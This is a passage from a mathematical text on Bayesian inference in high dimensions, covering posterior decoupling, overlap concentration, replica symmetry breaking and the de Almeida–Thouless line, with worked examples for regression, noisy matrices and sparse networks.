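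The relative entropy of the joint posterior of $k$ weights to the product of their marginals measures the dependence among them. For two Gaussians with correlation $c$ it is $-\frac12\ln(1-c^2)\approx c^2/2$, so each pair contributes about $0.085/N$ nats and a small group has about $0.043\,k^2/N$ in total. At $N=10{,}000$ this is $0.0004$ nats for 10 weights and $0.04$ nats for 100. The dependence still vanishes if $k$ grows with $N$, as long as $k^2/N$ tends to zero.

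For all $N$ weights the relative entropy is $\frac12\big[\sum_i\ln C_{ii}-\ln\det C\big]$. The determinant also gives the mutual information between the teacher and the data, $-\frac12\ln\det C$, which is $0.290$ nats per weight here. Hence

$$\frac1N\,D\Big(P(x\mid Y)\,\Big\|\,\prod_iP(x_i\mid Y)\Big)\to0.290+\tfrac12\ln0.618\approx0.050 .$$

With 10,000 weights, that is about 500 nats. The sum of $N^2$ squared correlations, each of order $1/N$, grows like $N$ even though each term shrinks.

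The calculation has a counterpart for every prior with independent components. The information that the data carry about the whole teacher always exceeds the sum of the information about each unknown separately, and the excess is exactly this relative entropy, averaged over data. Guo and Verdú computed the excess with the replica method, as the capacity that a communication system loses when it decodes each user separately instead of all users jointly. Per unknown it is

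$$\frac\alpha2\big(\eta-1-\ln\eta\big),\qquad\eta=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+E},$$

where $\eta$ is the multiuser efficiency. For $\pm1$ weights at $\alpha=\Delta=1$ it is $0.046$, close to the Gaussian value. For Gaussian weights with $\Delta=1$:

| $\alpha$ | error $E$ | typical correlation of two weights | relative entropy per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.781 | $0.33/\sqrt N$ | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.618 | $0.41/\sqrt N$ | 0.050 |
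| 2 | 0.414 | $0.46/\sqrt N$ | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.236 | $0.41/\sqrt N$ | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.099 | $0.30/\sqrt N$ | 0.022 |

For large $\alpha$ the last column falls like $1/(4\alpha)$, so the total is about $N^2/(4M)$. This is small compared with $N$ once $M\gg N$, but it goes to zero only if $M\gg N^2$. This agrees with *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out* (Sáenz and Sur, 2026), which reports that existing proofs for naive mean field cover problems with far fewer weights than examples, and that the approximation fails when the two numbers are proportional.

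In the noisy matrix problem, the excess is the first term of the mutual information formula, $\lambda(\rho-q)^2/4$ per unknown. For $\pm1$ entries at $\lambda=2$, with a weak hint to fix the global sign, the excess is $0.073$ nats per unknown, out of a total mutual information of $0.459$ nats per unknown.

A missing dependence of this size matters for sampling. In the regression problem, a student has the same mean squared residual on the training examples as the teacher, $\Delta=1$. Suppose instead that we draw every weight independently from its exact marginal. The posterior mean alone leaves a squared residual of $0.618$, and the independent fluctuations of the weights add $E=0.618$. The total is $1.236$, so the fit is enough to distinguish this sample from a student. In the true posterior, tiny correlations between the weights reduce the contribution of the fluctuations to $\Delta E/(\Delta+E)=0.382$,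 which brings the total to $1$.

Drawing a whole student requires the marginal of each unknown given those already drawn, as in Li's sampler. Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, call this sequential or ancestral sampling. The information adds up in the same way. Reveal the true weights one at a time, and let $t$ be the fraction still unknown. The next weight then sees interference from only $tN$ others, and at $\alpha=\Delta=1$

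$$r_t=\frac1{1+tE_t},\qquad E_t=\frac1{1+r_t}.$$

The data carry $\frac12\ln(1+r_t)$ nats of information about this weight. This equals $0.241$ at $t=1$, $0.289$ at $t=\frac12$ and $0.347$ at $t=0$. Averaging over $t$ with Simpson's rule gives $0.290$, the full information per weight. Guo and Verdú state the result as the principle that a receiver can achieve the joint capacity by decoding users one at a time and subtracting each user's signal before decoding the next, for any distribution of the transmitted symbols.

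### The variance of the overlap

The cavity section showed that the average squared covariance vanishes if the overlaps concentrate. An exact identity also gives the converse and leads to independence within small groups.

Fix the data. Let $m$ be the posterior mean and $C$ the posterior covariance matrix, for any prior. Two replicas are independent given the data, so

$$\big\langle(x^1\cdot x^2)^2\big\rangle=\sum_{i,j}\langle x_ix_j\rangle^2=\|C+mm^\top\|^2=\|C\|^2+2\,m^\top Cm+\|m\|^4 .$$

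Since $\langle x^1\cdot x^2\rangle=\|m\|^2$, subtracting its square leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_{12}\mid Y\big)=\frac{\|C\|^2+2\,m^\top Cm}{N^2}.$$

Neither term can be negative, because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The variance is therefore at least $\|C\|^2/N^2$, which is the average squared covariance over all pairs. If the unknowns are bounded, $|x_i|\le B$, then $\|m\|^2\le NB^2$ and $m^\top Cm\le\|m\|^2\,\|C\|$, which gives an upper bound as well:

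$$\frac{\|C\|^2}{N^2}\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(Q_{12}\mid Y)\;\le\;\frac{\|C\|^2}{N^2}+2B^2\,\frac{\|C\|}N .$$

So the posterior variance of the overlap vanishes exactly when the average squared covariance does. The overlap between a student and the teacher is bounded similarly, since its posterior variance is $x^{*\top}Cx^*/N^2\le B^2\|C\|/N$.

In the regression example, $\|C\|^2$ is $0.447N$. The posterior mean has covariance $I-C$ over datasets, so $m^\top Cm$ is on average $0.171N$. The overlap therefore has variance $0.79/N$. At $N=10{,}000$ its mean is $0.382$ and its standard deviation is about $0.009$.

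Vanishing covariances make pairs of $\pm1$ unknowns independent, because for two such variables the joint law differs from the product of the marginals only through their covariance. Larger groups need more than covariances, but the overlap controls them too. Write $\tilde x=x-m$ for the deviation from the posterior mean and $\tilde Q=\frac1N\tilde x^1\cdot\tilde x^2$ for the overlap of two such deviations. Then

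$$\frac1{N^k}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k}\big\langle\tilde x_{i_1}\tilde x_{i_2}\cdots\tilde x_{i_k}\big\rangle^2=\big\langle\tilde Q^{\,k}\big\rangle\le(4B^2)^{k-2}\,\frac{\|C\|^2}{N^2}\qquad(k\ge2).$$

The equality comes from writing each square as an average over two replicas and summing over the indices, and the inequality from $|\tilde Q|\le4B^2$ and $\langle\tilde Q^2\rangle=\|C\|^2/N^2$. For $\pm1$ unknowns the joint probability of a group is

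$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid Y)=\frac1{2^k}\Big\langle\prod_{i\le k}\big(1+x_im_i+x_i\tilde s_i\big)\Big\rangle ,$$

where $\tilde s_i$ denotes the deviation of a student's $i$-th entry. The terms without any $\tilde s_i$ form the product of the marginals. Terms with one $\tilde s_i$ average to zero, and those with two or more are small for all but a vanishing fraction of groups. Concentration of the overlap under the posterior is therefore enough for decoupling at every fixed $k$. The bound gives no control once $k$ grows in proportion to $N$, as it must not, given the regression example.

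Unknowns that take more than two values can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated. One must then apply the same argument to $x_i^p$ in place of $x_i$, using the overlaps of powers $\frac1N\sum_i(x_i^1x_i^2)^p$ for $p=1,2,3,\dots$.

### A weak hint forces the overlap to concentrate

In matched inference one can prove concentration without solving the model. The proof gives the student a little extra information, one direct measurement of every unknown,

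$$y_i'=\sqrt s\,x_i^*+w_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

with independent standard Gaussian noise $w_i$ and a small strength $s$. At $s=0.01$ this hint alone would let a student guess a $\pm1$ unknown correctly only 54% of the time. By the I-MMSE relation the free entropy per unknown changes by at most $\rho s/2$, so a hint whose strength tends to zero leaves its limit unchanged.

Now increase $s$ by a tiny amount $ds$, which amounts to one more very weak measurement $dy_i=x_i^*\,ds+dw_i$ of each unknown, where $dw_i$ has variance $ds$. The posterior mean moves by

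$$dm=C\,(dy-m\,ds).$$

In matched inference the bracket has mean zero given the earlier data, since $m$ is the correct expectation of $x^*$. Its components are independent with variance $ds$. The expected change of $m$ is therefore zero and its expected squared length is $\|C\|^2ds$. Dividing by $N$ and using $\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}\rangle=\frac1N\mathbb E\|m\|^2$ gives

$$\frac d{ds}\,\mathbb E\langle Q_{12}\rangle=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\|C\|^2 .$$

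For a single unknown this is the formula $\psi''(r)=\frac12\mathbb E[v^2]$ for the scalar channel.

The average overlap cannot exceed $\rho$. If the average squared covariance $\|C\|^2/N^2$ stayed of order one, the overlap would have to rise at a rate proportional to $N$, which it can do only over a very short range of $s$. Integrating from $s_0$ to $2s_0$ and dividing by the length of the interval gives

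$$\frac1{s_0}\int_{s_0}^{2s_0}\frac{\mathbb E\|C\|^2}{N^2}\,ds\le\frac{\rho}{s_0N}.$$

Likewise, the hint strengths $s$ at which the average squared covariance exceeds $\delta$ have total length at most $\rho/(\delta N)$, which is $0.01$ for $N=10{,}000$, $\rho=1$ and $\delta=0.01$. The hint can weaken as $N$ grows, provided that $s_0N\to\infty$. Some models need the hint. For example, in the $\pm1$ matrix model above its threshold, the symmetry between $x$ and $-x$ keeps the covariances large until $s$ is well above $1/N$.

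Together with the variance identity, the bound implies that the posterior variance of the overlap, averaged over the strength of the hint, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{s_0N}$. Barbier proves the same rate when each unknown is a vector with a fixed number of components, so the overlap is a small matrix. The proof assumes a matched model and bounded unknowns, but no particular structure in the prior or the likelihood.

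That bound covers only students who share one dataset, so the average $\langle Q_{12}\rangle$ could still differ between datasets. The proof that it does not differ relies on the free entropy. For each dataset, the derivative of $\frac1N\ln Z$ with respect to $s$ is closely related to half the overlap, and $\frac1N\ln Z$ becomes convex in $s$ after a small correction. Two convex functions that are close in value also have close slopes, except where the slope changes abruptly. So if $\frac1N\ln Z$ stays within about $1/\sqrt N$ of its average, the overlap stays near its average for most values of the strength $s$.

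Barbier and Panchenko (2020), in *Strong Replica Symmetry in High-Dimensional Optimal Bayesian Inference*, give the resulting bound for scalar unknowns. Averaged over hint strengths between $s_0/2$ and $s_0$, the mean squared deviation of the overlap is at most of order $(s_0^4N)^{-1/3}$, so the hint must now fade more slowly than $N^{-1/4}$ for the bound to vanish. The bound is loose compared with the deviations of order $1/\sqrt N$ that the central limit theorem gives for the noisy matrix, but the argument applies at every noise level and to many models.

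### What the conditions exclude

The general theorems on decoupling require a matched model, a prior under which the unknowns are independent and bounded, a free entropy that concentrates, and exchangeability, meaning that permuting the unknowns does not change the law of the random posterior. Simple examples show how decoupling could fail without the last two conditions.

With a weak hint, the unknowns can be nearly independent given the data even when no single scalar channel describes every dataset. This happens for the noisy $\pm1$ matrix if a coin flip, whose result the student knows, sets $\lambda$ to $\frac12$ or to 2 for the whole dataset. The model is still matched, but the overlap is near $0$ in half of the datasets and near $0.62$ in the others. The free entropy also differs between the two kinds of dataset by an amount that does not shrink with $N$.

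To see why exchangeability is needed, add to the same matrix one noiseless measurement of the product $x_1^*x_2^*$. A single pair has a negligible effect on an average over $N^2$ pairs, so the overlap still concentrates. But the measurement determines whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so they never become independent under the posterior. Concentration of the overlap implies decoupling only for typical unknowns, and exchangeability extends this to any unknowns chosen in advance.

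Barbier warns that when the prior and likelihood are arbitrary, the free entropy may not concentrate, or its concentration may be very hard to prove. The proof is straightforward if the prior has independent components and the observations are independent given the unknowns, as in both running models. When one generalised linear model produces the hidden variables that feed a second, those variables have a complicated prior, and proving concentration took considerable effort in earlier work.

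The theorems also describe the model with the hint. Its free entropy has the same limit as the original model's, but its posterior may not resemble the original posterior, as the tie between $x$ and $-x$ shows. Extending the conclusion to $s=0$ requires a separate argument. For generalised linear models, the theorem on the limiting overlap provides this argument wherever the potential has a unique maximiser.

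### Replica results for one unknown and for several

The name "decoupling principle" comes from Guo and Verdú. They consider one user in a large communication system and the joint law of the transmitted symbol, a sample from the receiver's posterior and the posterior mean. They claim that, as the system grows, this law converges to that of the same three quantities in a scalar Gaussian channel, for nearly every realisation of the random code matrix. If the users transmit with different powers, interference reduces every user's signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor $\eta$. Guo and Verdú explicitly assume that the free entropy concentrates, the replica limit is valid and replica symmetry holds.

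Their simulation with 8 users and 12 measurements used $\pm1$ symbols at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 decibels, or $1.58$. Solving the fixed-point equation gives $\eta\approx0.69$ and an effective signal-to-noise ratio of $1.10$. The theory therefore predicts that about 15% of the symbols are wrong, compared with 10% for a user alone on the channel. The matching histograms support the scalar form of a single marginal, but they do not test independence between users. If correlations are about as large as in the regression example, $0.41/\sqrt N$, the correlation between any two of the 8 users would be roughly $0.15$.

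The stationary-point argument in the replica calculation keeps only terms of order $N$ in the exponent. These terms determine averages over very many unknowns, such as the overlap, but a few individual unknowns contribute terms of order one, which the argument drops. *Microscopic Analysis for Decoupling Principle of Linear Vector Channel* (Nakamura and Tanaka, 2008) therefore keeps a fixed number $L$ of unknowns outside the integral and carries the calculation to order one. The $L$ unknowns are too few to move the stationary point, so the calculation evaluates their factor at the stationary point of the whole system.

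The result is $L$ scalar Gaussian channels with independent noise. The $L$ unknowns may depend on one another under the prior, provided they are independent of the other unknowns. Their joint posterior then keeps this dependence, and the data add none beyond it. Nakamura and Tanaka allow any smooth likelihood that factorizes over the observations, and the entries of the matrix need not be Gaussian. Their formula gives the joint distribution of the teacher and one student, averaged over matrices. They derived it with the replica method, and it remains unproved.

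### Overlaps among many replicas, for sparse graphs

When the posterior decouples, the marginals of any small group of unknowns determine their joint distribution given the data, but the marginals themselves vary from one unknown to another. In a dense model such as the noisy matrix, the cavity fields are Gaussian, and the number $r$ fixes the distribution of the marginals. In a sparse model, each unknown takes part in only a few observations, and no single number describes how the marginals vary. For example, in community detection on a network where each person has a handful of links, someone without links keeps the prior, while someone with one link has a field that depends almost entirely on that neighbour.

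For $\pm1$ unknowns the natural description uses overlaps among $n$ replicas (multioverlaps),

$$R_{1\dots n}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nx_i^1x_i^2\cdots x_i^n,\qquad\langle R_{1\dots n}\rangle=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nm_i^n .$$

The $n$-replica overlap averages the $n$-th powers of the posterior means, and the overlaps for all $n$ together determine how the posterior means are distributed across the unknowns. At fixed data, each of these overlaps concentrates whenever the ordinary overlap does, because its variance is at most $n$ times the average absolute covariance between two unknowns. This concentration is not enough to ensure that the overlaps take the same values in every large dataset.

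A weak Gaussian hint cannot achieve this, since the information it gives about unknown $i$ is $\frac s2(1-m_i^2)$, which depends on $m_i$ only through its square. Barbier and Panchenko add hints of another kind. They pick a few unknowns at random and, for each, observe a random number from an exponential distribution with rate $1+\kappa x_i^*$, for a range of fixed strengths $\kappa$. The number of these observations is large compared with $\sqrt N$ but small compared with $N$, so they are too few to change the limiting free entropy. However, the strength of each one does not vanish, and its effect on the free entropy involves every power of the posterior mean.

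Barbier and Panchenko derive a family of identities from how the free entropy responds to these hints. Franz and de Sanctis first found these identities, partly heuristically, in spin glasses. The identities imply that once the two-replica overlap concentrates, every multioverlap also concentrates, over both students and datasets. For non-binary unknowns in $[-1,1]$, Barbier and Panchenko prove the same for overlaps built from arbitrary powers of the entries, after adding a Gaussian hint about each power $(x_i^*)^p$.

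In the limit, each unknown $i$ therefore has its own random marginal $\mu_i$. The replicas of that unknown are independent draws from $\mu_i$, and the marginals of different unknowns are independent draws from one common law. This holds along suitable sequences of system sizes and hint strengths, and the common law may depend on the sequence, so the theorem does not show that the limit is unique.

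Barbier and Panchenko also state that unknowns become independent when one averages over both students and data. For one student and a fixed prior, this follows immediately because, by the Nishimori identity, the student has the same law as the teacher, whose entries are independent. The version with several replicas of each unknown is stronger because it constrains the marginals for a given dataset.

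### Leave-one-out theorems from 2026

The argument from hints and the Nishimori identity does not apply when the statistician's prior is wrong, but the shape of the posterior can still guarantee decoupling. If the negative log-posterior has curvature at least $c>0$ in every direction, the Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $C$ by $1/c$. Then $\|C\|^2/N^2\le1/(c^2N)$, whether or not the model is correct. In the regression example $c=1$, so the bound is $1/N$, while the true value is $0.447/N$.

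Sáenz and Sur work in this setting. Their examples have Gaussian inputs, and the teacher is a fixed sequence of weights whose values approach some distribution. The student uses a generalised linear model with a concave log-likelihood, such as logistic regression, and a smooth prior whose logarithm is strongly concave. The student's prior need not match the teacher's distribution. For any fixed set of weights, they prove that the posterior marginals converge jointly to independent laws of the form

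$$p_j(x)\;\propto\;P_S(x)\,\exp\Big\{-\frac{(x-a\,x_j^*-\sigma Z_j)^2}{2v}\Big\},$$

where $P_S$ is the student's prior and the $Z_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The constants $a$, $\sigma$ and $v$ solve a system of equations for three overlaps, as in the replica calculation for a wrong model. In the matched case they reduce to $a=1$ and $\sigma^2=v=1/r$, the effective scalar channel.

The proof removes one weight and one example, as the cavity argument does. It writes the full posterior as the leave-one-out posterior multiplied by a factor that depends on what was removed, and shows that this factor becomes Gaussian. Sáenz and Sur compare this with Le Cam's classical theory, in which the likelihood of a fixed number of parameters becomes Gaussian near the truth as the data accumulate. The prior has no effect in the classical limit, but it does here because the data give only a finite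 amount of information about each weight.

In logistic regression with $\pm1$ teacher weights, the posterior mean under a standard Gaussian prior has a much smaller error than the maximum-likelihood estimate at every ratio of weights to examples where that estimate exists. This holds even though the prior is very different from the distribution of the teacher's weights.

The theorem does not cover the binary perceptron or sparse priors, which are among the most important cases in earlier sections, because a strongly log-concave prior cannot put all its mass on $\pm1$ or a positive fraction of it exactly at zero. Several solutions can coexist in these cases. The teacher itself may still be sparse or binary. Sáenz and Sur also assume, rather than prove, that the system for the overlaps has a unique solution.

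Mordecki and colleagues use the same idea for their theorem on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet at high temperature. The theorem bounds the distance between the exact marginal of one spin and the cavity prediction $\mu_i$:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|P(x_i\mid J)-\mu_i\big\|_{\rm TV}^2\le\frac{\text{const}}{N^{1/8}} .$$

The total variation distance on the left is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two laws, over all functions with values in $[-1,1]$. The proof uses the fact that the overlap's mean squared deviation is at most of order $1/N$, which they derive from a functional inequality for high-temperature magnets.

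The small exponent comes from the method of comparison. Changing from the cavity measure to the full one involves an average over students, which the proof replaces with an average over $K$ replicas, making an error of order $1/\sqrt K$. Replacing the $K$ cavity fields with their limiting Gaussians adds an error of order at most $\sqrt{K^3/N}$. Both errors are of order $N^{-1/8}$ at $K=N^{1/4}$, so halving the bound requires a system 256 times larger.

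Mordecki and colleagues contribute a method that relies little on Gaussian couplings, while earlier proofs had already established the convergence at the optimal rate. Their theorem covers the marginal of one spin, not the joint law of several. They expect the method to extend to Bayesian inference, matched or mismatched, provided that the overlap concentrates.

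## When decoupling fails and how it shows

A posterior that mixes two groups of solutions does not factorise, even if the unknowns are independent within each group. Suppose that group $A$ has posterior weight $w$ and means $m_i^A$, and group $B$ has weight $1-w$ and means $m_i^B$. Learning the value of one unknown changes the odds between the groups, and this changes the distribution of every other unknown. For $i\ne j$,

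$$C_{ij}\approx w(1-w)(m_i^A-m_i^B)(m_j^A-m_j^B),\qquad \frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2\approx\big[w(1-w)\,d^2\big]^2,\qquad d^2=\frac1N\|m^A-m^B\|^2 .$$

The average squared covariance does not shrink as $N$ grows, so the overlap does not concentrate either.

### Sign symmetry

In the noisy $\pm1$ matrix, the two groups are the vectors near one solution and their negatives. The groups have equal weight and opposite means, so $d^2=4q$ and the average squared covariance is $q^2$, which is $0.38$ at $\lambda=2$. Every marginal is fifty-fifty, so only the pairs carry information, with $\langle x_ix_j\rangle\approx m_im_j$, where $m$ is the mean within one group. The histogram of overlaps between students has two equal peaks, at $q$ and $-q$.

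Other symmetries have the same effect. In the stochastic block model, a random network whose link probabilities depend on hidden communities, renaming equivalent communities does not change the data. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová, 2018) therefore compares an estimate with the truth up to a global relabelling. *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (2014) still counts systems with these symmetries as replica symmetric and multiplies the expected number of peaks by the size of the symmetry group.

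A vanishing hint, meaning a direct measurement of every unknown at a small strength $s$, removes the symmetry because it also measures the global sign, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about $sNq$. At $\lambda=2$, $N=10{,}000$ and $s=0.001$ this ratio is $6.2$, and the hint gives the wrong half more weight in only about $0.6\%$ of datasets. At $s=0.01$ this practically never happens, yet the hint adds only $0.01$ to an effective signal-to-noise ratio of $1.24$. Barbier and Panchenko compare the hint with the small magnetic field that selects one magnetisation of a magnet below its critical temperature and is removed after taking $N$ to infinity.

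Flipping the signs of samples to agree with a reference vector, as in the Monte Carlo check of the TAP means, also breaks the sign symmetry, but it creates a spurious overlap below the threshold. At $\lambda=0.5$ and $N=10{,}000$, the overlap of two samples fluctuates around zero with standard deviation $0.014$, and after flipping it averages $0.011$. Unlike a real overlap, the spurious one shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

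### Two solutions at a first-order transition

When the free entropies of two fixed points cross, neither has a clear majority of the posterior weight. They cross at $\lambda=0.542$ in the matrix-tensor model with $\mu=6$, and near $\alpha=1.245$ in the $\pm1$ perceptron.

The logarithm of each solution's weight varies from dataset to dataset by an amount of order $\sqrt N$, so in a single large dataset one solution usually outweighs the other by a factor exponential in $\sqrt N$. The dominant solution differs between datasets, so a histogram that pools many datasets has two peaks. This happens over a range of $\alpha$ with width of order $1/\sqrt N$. In the perceptron, the free entropy of the partial solution falls by about $0.40$ per unit of $\alpha$, so a fluctuation of $0.01$ per weight (the natural size at $N=10{,}000$) moves the transition by about $0.025$.

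Moving $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ by more than this width fixes the problem, because one solution then holds nearly all the weight in nearly every dataset. At the transition itself, one can still compute the marginals within each solution, using that solution's own $r$. Because a Markov chain hardly ever crosses from one solution to the other, a single run will not reveal the problem, but comparing a run started at the teacher with one started at random will.

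### A wrong model and the de Almeida–Thouless line

A student with the wrong prior or noise level loses the protection of the Nishimori identity, and replica symmetry can then break. To see when, take the noisy $\pm1$ matrix with a student at inverse temperature $\beta$, and change the field on $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta$. The mean of $x_i$ moves by $v_i\delta$, where $v_i$ is its posterior variance. This changes the field on each $x_j$ by $\beta J_{ij}v_i\delta$, the means of those unknowns move in turn, and the disturbance spreads through the system. The couplings have random signs, so the squares of the responses add up, and each step multiplies their sum by

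$$g=\beta^2\lambda\,\mathbb E[v^2].$$

The response of $x_j$ to a field on $x_i$ is the covariance $C_{ij}$. Summing over all steps gives a geometric series,

$$\frac{\|C\|^2}N\to\frac{\mathbb E[v^2]}{1-g},$$

the same form as for linear regression. While $g<1$ the sum is finite and the average squared covariance falls like $1/N$. As $g$ approaches 1 the sum diverges. The condition $g\le1$ is the de Almeida–Thouless condition, which those two physicists found in 1978 by testing the stability of the replica-symmetric solution.

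In matched inference $g$ equals the slope of the scalar iteration at its fixed point, so every stable solution meets the condition. At $\lambda=2$, $g=0.52$ and $\|C\|^2/N=0.54$. Mismatched students at the same $\lambda$ have these values:

| $\beta$ | noise variance assumed, relative to the true one | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
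| 3 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

The student loses replica symmetry at $\beta\approx2.1$, on assuming slightly less than half the true noise variance.

Antenucci, Krzakala and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Survey Propagation for Statistical Inference*, map out this family of mismatched students. They also show that $g$ governs the convergence of AMP, because each iteration multiplies the squared length of a small random error in the fields by $g$. In their runs with $N=5000$, AMP converged in fewer than 100 iterations well inside the stable region and had not converged after 1000 outside it. *The planted XY model* (2022) reports that stability and AMP convergence also coincide when the unknowns are angles instead of signs. But convergence does not guarantee a useful answer. For $\lambda$ between 1 and about $1.08$, Antenucci and colleagues find stable mismatched solutions whose squared error is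 above 1, the error of answering zero for every unknown.

Camilli and colleagues work out a case where the prior is wrong instead. The teacher's entries are Gaussian with variance $a$, while the student believes that they are $\pm1$. They prove that the replica-symmetric formula holds exactly when the corresponding $g$ is at most 1. If $a\ge1$ this is always so. For $\lambda\le1$ it is immediate. For larger $\lambda$ the fixed point satisfies $1-q=1/(\lambda a)$, and $v\le1$, so

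$$g=\lambda\,\mathbb E[v^2]\le\lambda\,\mathbb E[v]=\lambda(1-q)=\frac1a\le1 .$$

Replica symmetry thus holds when the signal is at least as strong as the student assumes. For smaller $a$, it breaks in a region with $\lambda>1$. In preliminary tests in this region, the AMP means were still oscillating after 10,000 iterations.

Local stability does not settle the matter in every model, because a distant solution can take over while the replica-symmetric one is still stable. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with a uniform external field $h$ was the standard test case. Toninelli had shown that replica symmetry fails when $g>1$. Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved the converse, that the replica-symmetric free energy is correct whenever

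$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{sech}^4\big(\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z+h\big)\le1 ,\qquad q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z+h\big).$$

*A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) gives a quantitative bound over the same region. For magnets whose spins also interact in larger groups, explicit counterexamples show the analogous condition is not sufficient.

### What replaces the single field

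Beyond the line, two students who see the same data no longer have one typical overlap. The order parameter becomes the probability distribution of the overlap, called the Parisi measure. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) determines its shape for every positive field and temperature. If replica symmetry breaks, the possible overlaps fill an interval from $q_->0$ to $q_+<1$. The distribution has a smooth positive density inside the interval and an atom (a value with positive probability) at each end. More than $\frac38$ of pairs of students have the largest overlap $q_+$. Without an external field, the interval starts at zero and only the upper atom remains.

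The cavity field changes accordingly. In a replica-symmetric system its posterior mean is $h+\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z$, with one Gaussian $z$ that all students share. In the Parisi solution the field builds up in stages, as a random path $Y_t$ that starts at $h$:

$$dY_t=P(t)\,\partial_xU(t,Y_t)\,dt+dW_t,\qquad 0\le t\le\lambda q_+ .$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion, $P(t)$ is the probability that two students have overlap at most $t/\lambda$, and $U$ solves a partial differential equation that contains $P$. Up to $t=\lambda q_-$ there is no drift, and the path gives a Gaussian that all students share. Between $\lambda q_-$ and $\lambda q_+$ the path differs between groups of students, and the drift accounts for the larger weight of some groups. For one dataset, each unknown therefore has many fields, one per group. Within a group, the mean of a spin is $\tanh Y$ at the end of the path, and the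 full marginal is an average over groups. The covariances remain large because moving between groups changes many unknowns together.

The best remedy is to correct the model, and the crudest is to raise the assumed noise. A wrong model can also be tuned until the student's overlap with the teacher equals the overlap between students. In an example of Antenucci and colleagues, $\lambda=1.25$ and the student assumes a noise variance of $0.5$ instead of $0.8$. The overlap with the teacher is then $0.29$, the overlap between students is $0.52$, and the error is $0.94$, against an optimum of $0.776$. If the student also wrongly assumes that only $62.3\%$ of the entries are non-zero, both overlaps become $0.224$ and the error falls to $0.776$. Antenucci and colleagues conjecture that any parameters that make the overlaps equal reach the Bayes-optimal error. They found no exceptions but could not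 explain why this happens. Maximising the free entropy over the assumed fraction does not find this point, because the free entropy keeps rising until every entry is assumed non-zero.

One can also change the algorithm. Approximate survey propagation, from the same work, gives the student $s$ copies of the unknowns, each of which must explain the same data with independent noise. It passes messages about all the copies jointly, then treats $s$ as a continuous parameter. At $s=1$ it is AMP. With other values it converges in a larger region and can reach lower errors, and its state evolution reproduces the equations for one level of replica symmetry breaking. *Generalized Approximate Survey Propagation for High-Dimensional Estimation* (2019) extends the method to generalised linear models, where it also improves on mismatched AMP, and *K-step Vector Approximate Survey Propagation* (2024) extends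 it to several levels of symmetry breaking.

### Sparse graphs and the distribution of fields

On a sparse graph the cavity field adds up a few large contributions instead of thousands of tiny ones, so it need not be Gaussian. Take a network where every person has three links, and each link carries a report on whether its two ends belong to the same camp. The report is correct with probability $p$. With $K=\frac12\ln\frac p{1-p}$ and $J_{ik}=\pm1$ for the report, the cavity fields satisfy

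$$h_{i\to j}=\sum_{k\in\partial i\setminus j}\mathrm{artanh}\big[\tanh(KJ_{ik})\,\tanh h_{k\to i}\big],$$

a sum over only two neighbours. At $K=1$ the reports are correct $88\%$ of the time. Suppose that someone even reveals the camps of all three neighbours of person $i$. The field on $i$, multiplied by the true label, is then $3$, $1$, $-1$ or $-3$, with probabilities $0.683$, $0.277$, $0.038$ and $0.002$. No Gaussian with a single parameter $r$ describes these four values.

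The order parameter is therefore the whole distribution of fields, and the cavity equations become equations for distributions. The usual method for solving them is population dynamics, which Pérez Castillo (2026) applies to the spectra of sparse matrices in *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices*. The method stores a large list of fields, repeatedly picks a few at random, combines them through the cavity equation with freshly drawn reports, and writes the result back into the list. *Bayesian Inference with Structured Signal* runs it for 1000 rounds on lists of $10^5$ fields, once from a start that contains the teacher and once from a nearly uninformed start.

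A trace of the single-parameter theory survives. A field $h$ corresponds to odds of $e^{2h}$ in favour of $+1$, and in matched inference the odds are correct on average. The fields, multiplied by the teacher's labels, therefore obey

$$P(h)=e^{2h}P(-h).$$

The four probabilities above satisfy this relation, since $0.277/0.038\approx e^2$ and $0.683/0.0017\approx e^6$. For a Gaussian, the relation means that the mean equals the variance, as in the effective scalar channel.

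Decoupling holds for people chosen at random, who are usually far apart in the network, but not for linked ones. While the data are too weak for inference, the covariance of two people at distance $\ell$ has size $t^\ell$, where $t=\tanh K=2p-1$, and there are $3\cdot2^{\ell-1}$ people at that distance. Hence

$$\sum_jC_{ij}^2=1+\sum_{\ell\ge1}3\cdot2^{\ell-1}t^{2\ell}=1+\frac{3t^2}{1-2t^2}.$$

At $p=0.75$ the sum is $2.5$, even though two linked people keep a covariance of size $0.5$ at every $N$. The series diverges at $2t^2=1$, or $p=0.854$, which is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Here $2t^2$ has the same role as $g$. *Bayesian Inference with Structured Signal* finds that belief propagation recovers the camps as well as possible from this threshold upward.

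Some dense results carry over to sparse graphs unchanged. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues find that two communities of unequal size produce a hard region when the smaller one contains less than $\frac12-\frac1{\sqrt{12}}=0.211$ of the people, the same fraction found earlier for the noisy matrix. This holds for every distribution of the number of links. But with four equal communities, the local structure matters. There is never a hard region close to the threshold if people link mostly within their community, but one appears if they link mostly outside it and have few links.

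### Clusters that the overlap does not show

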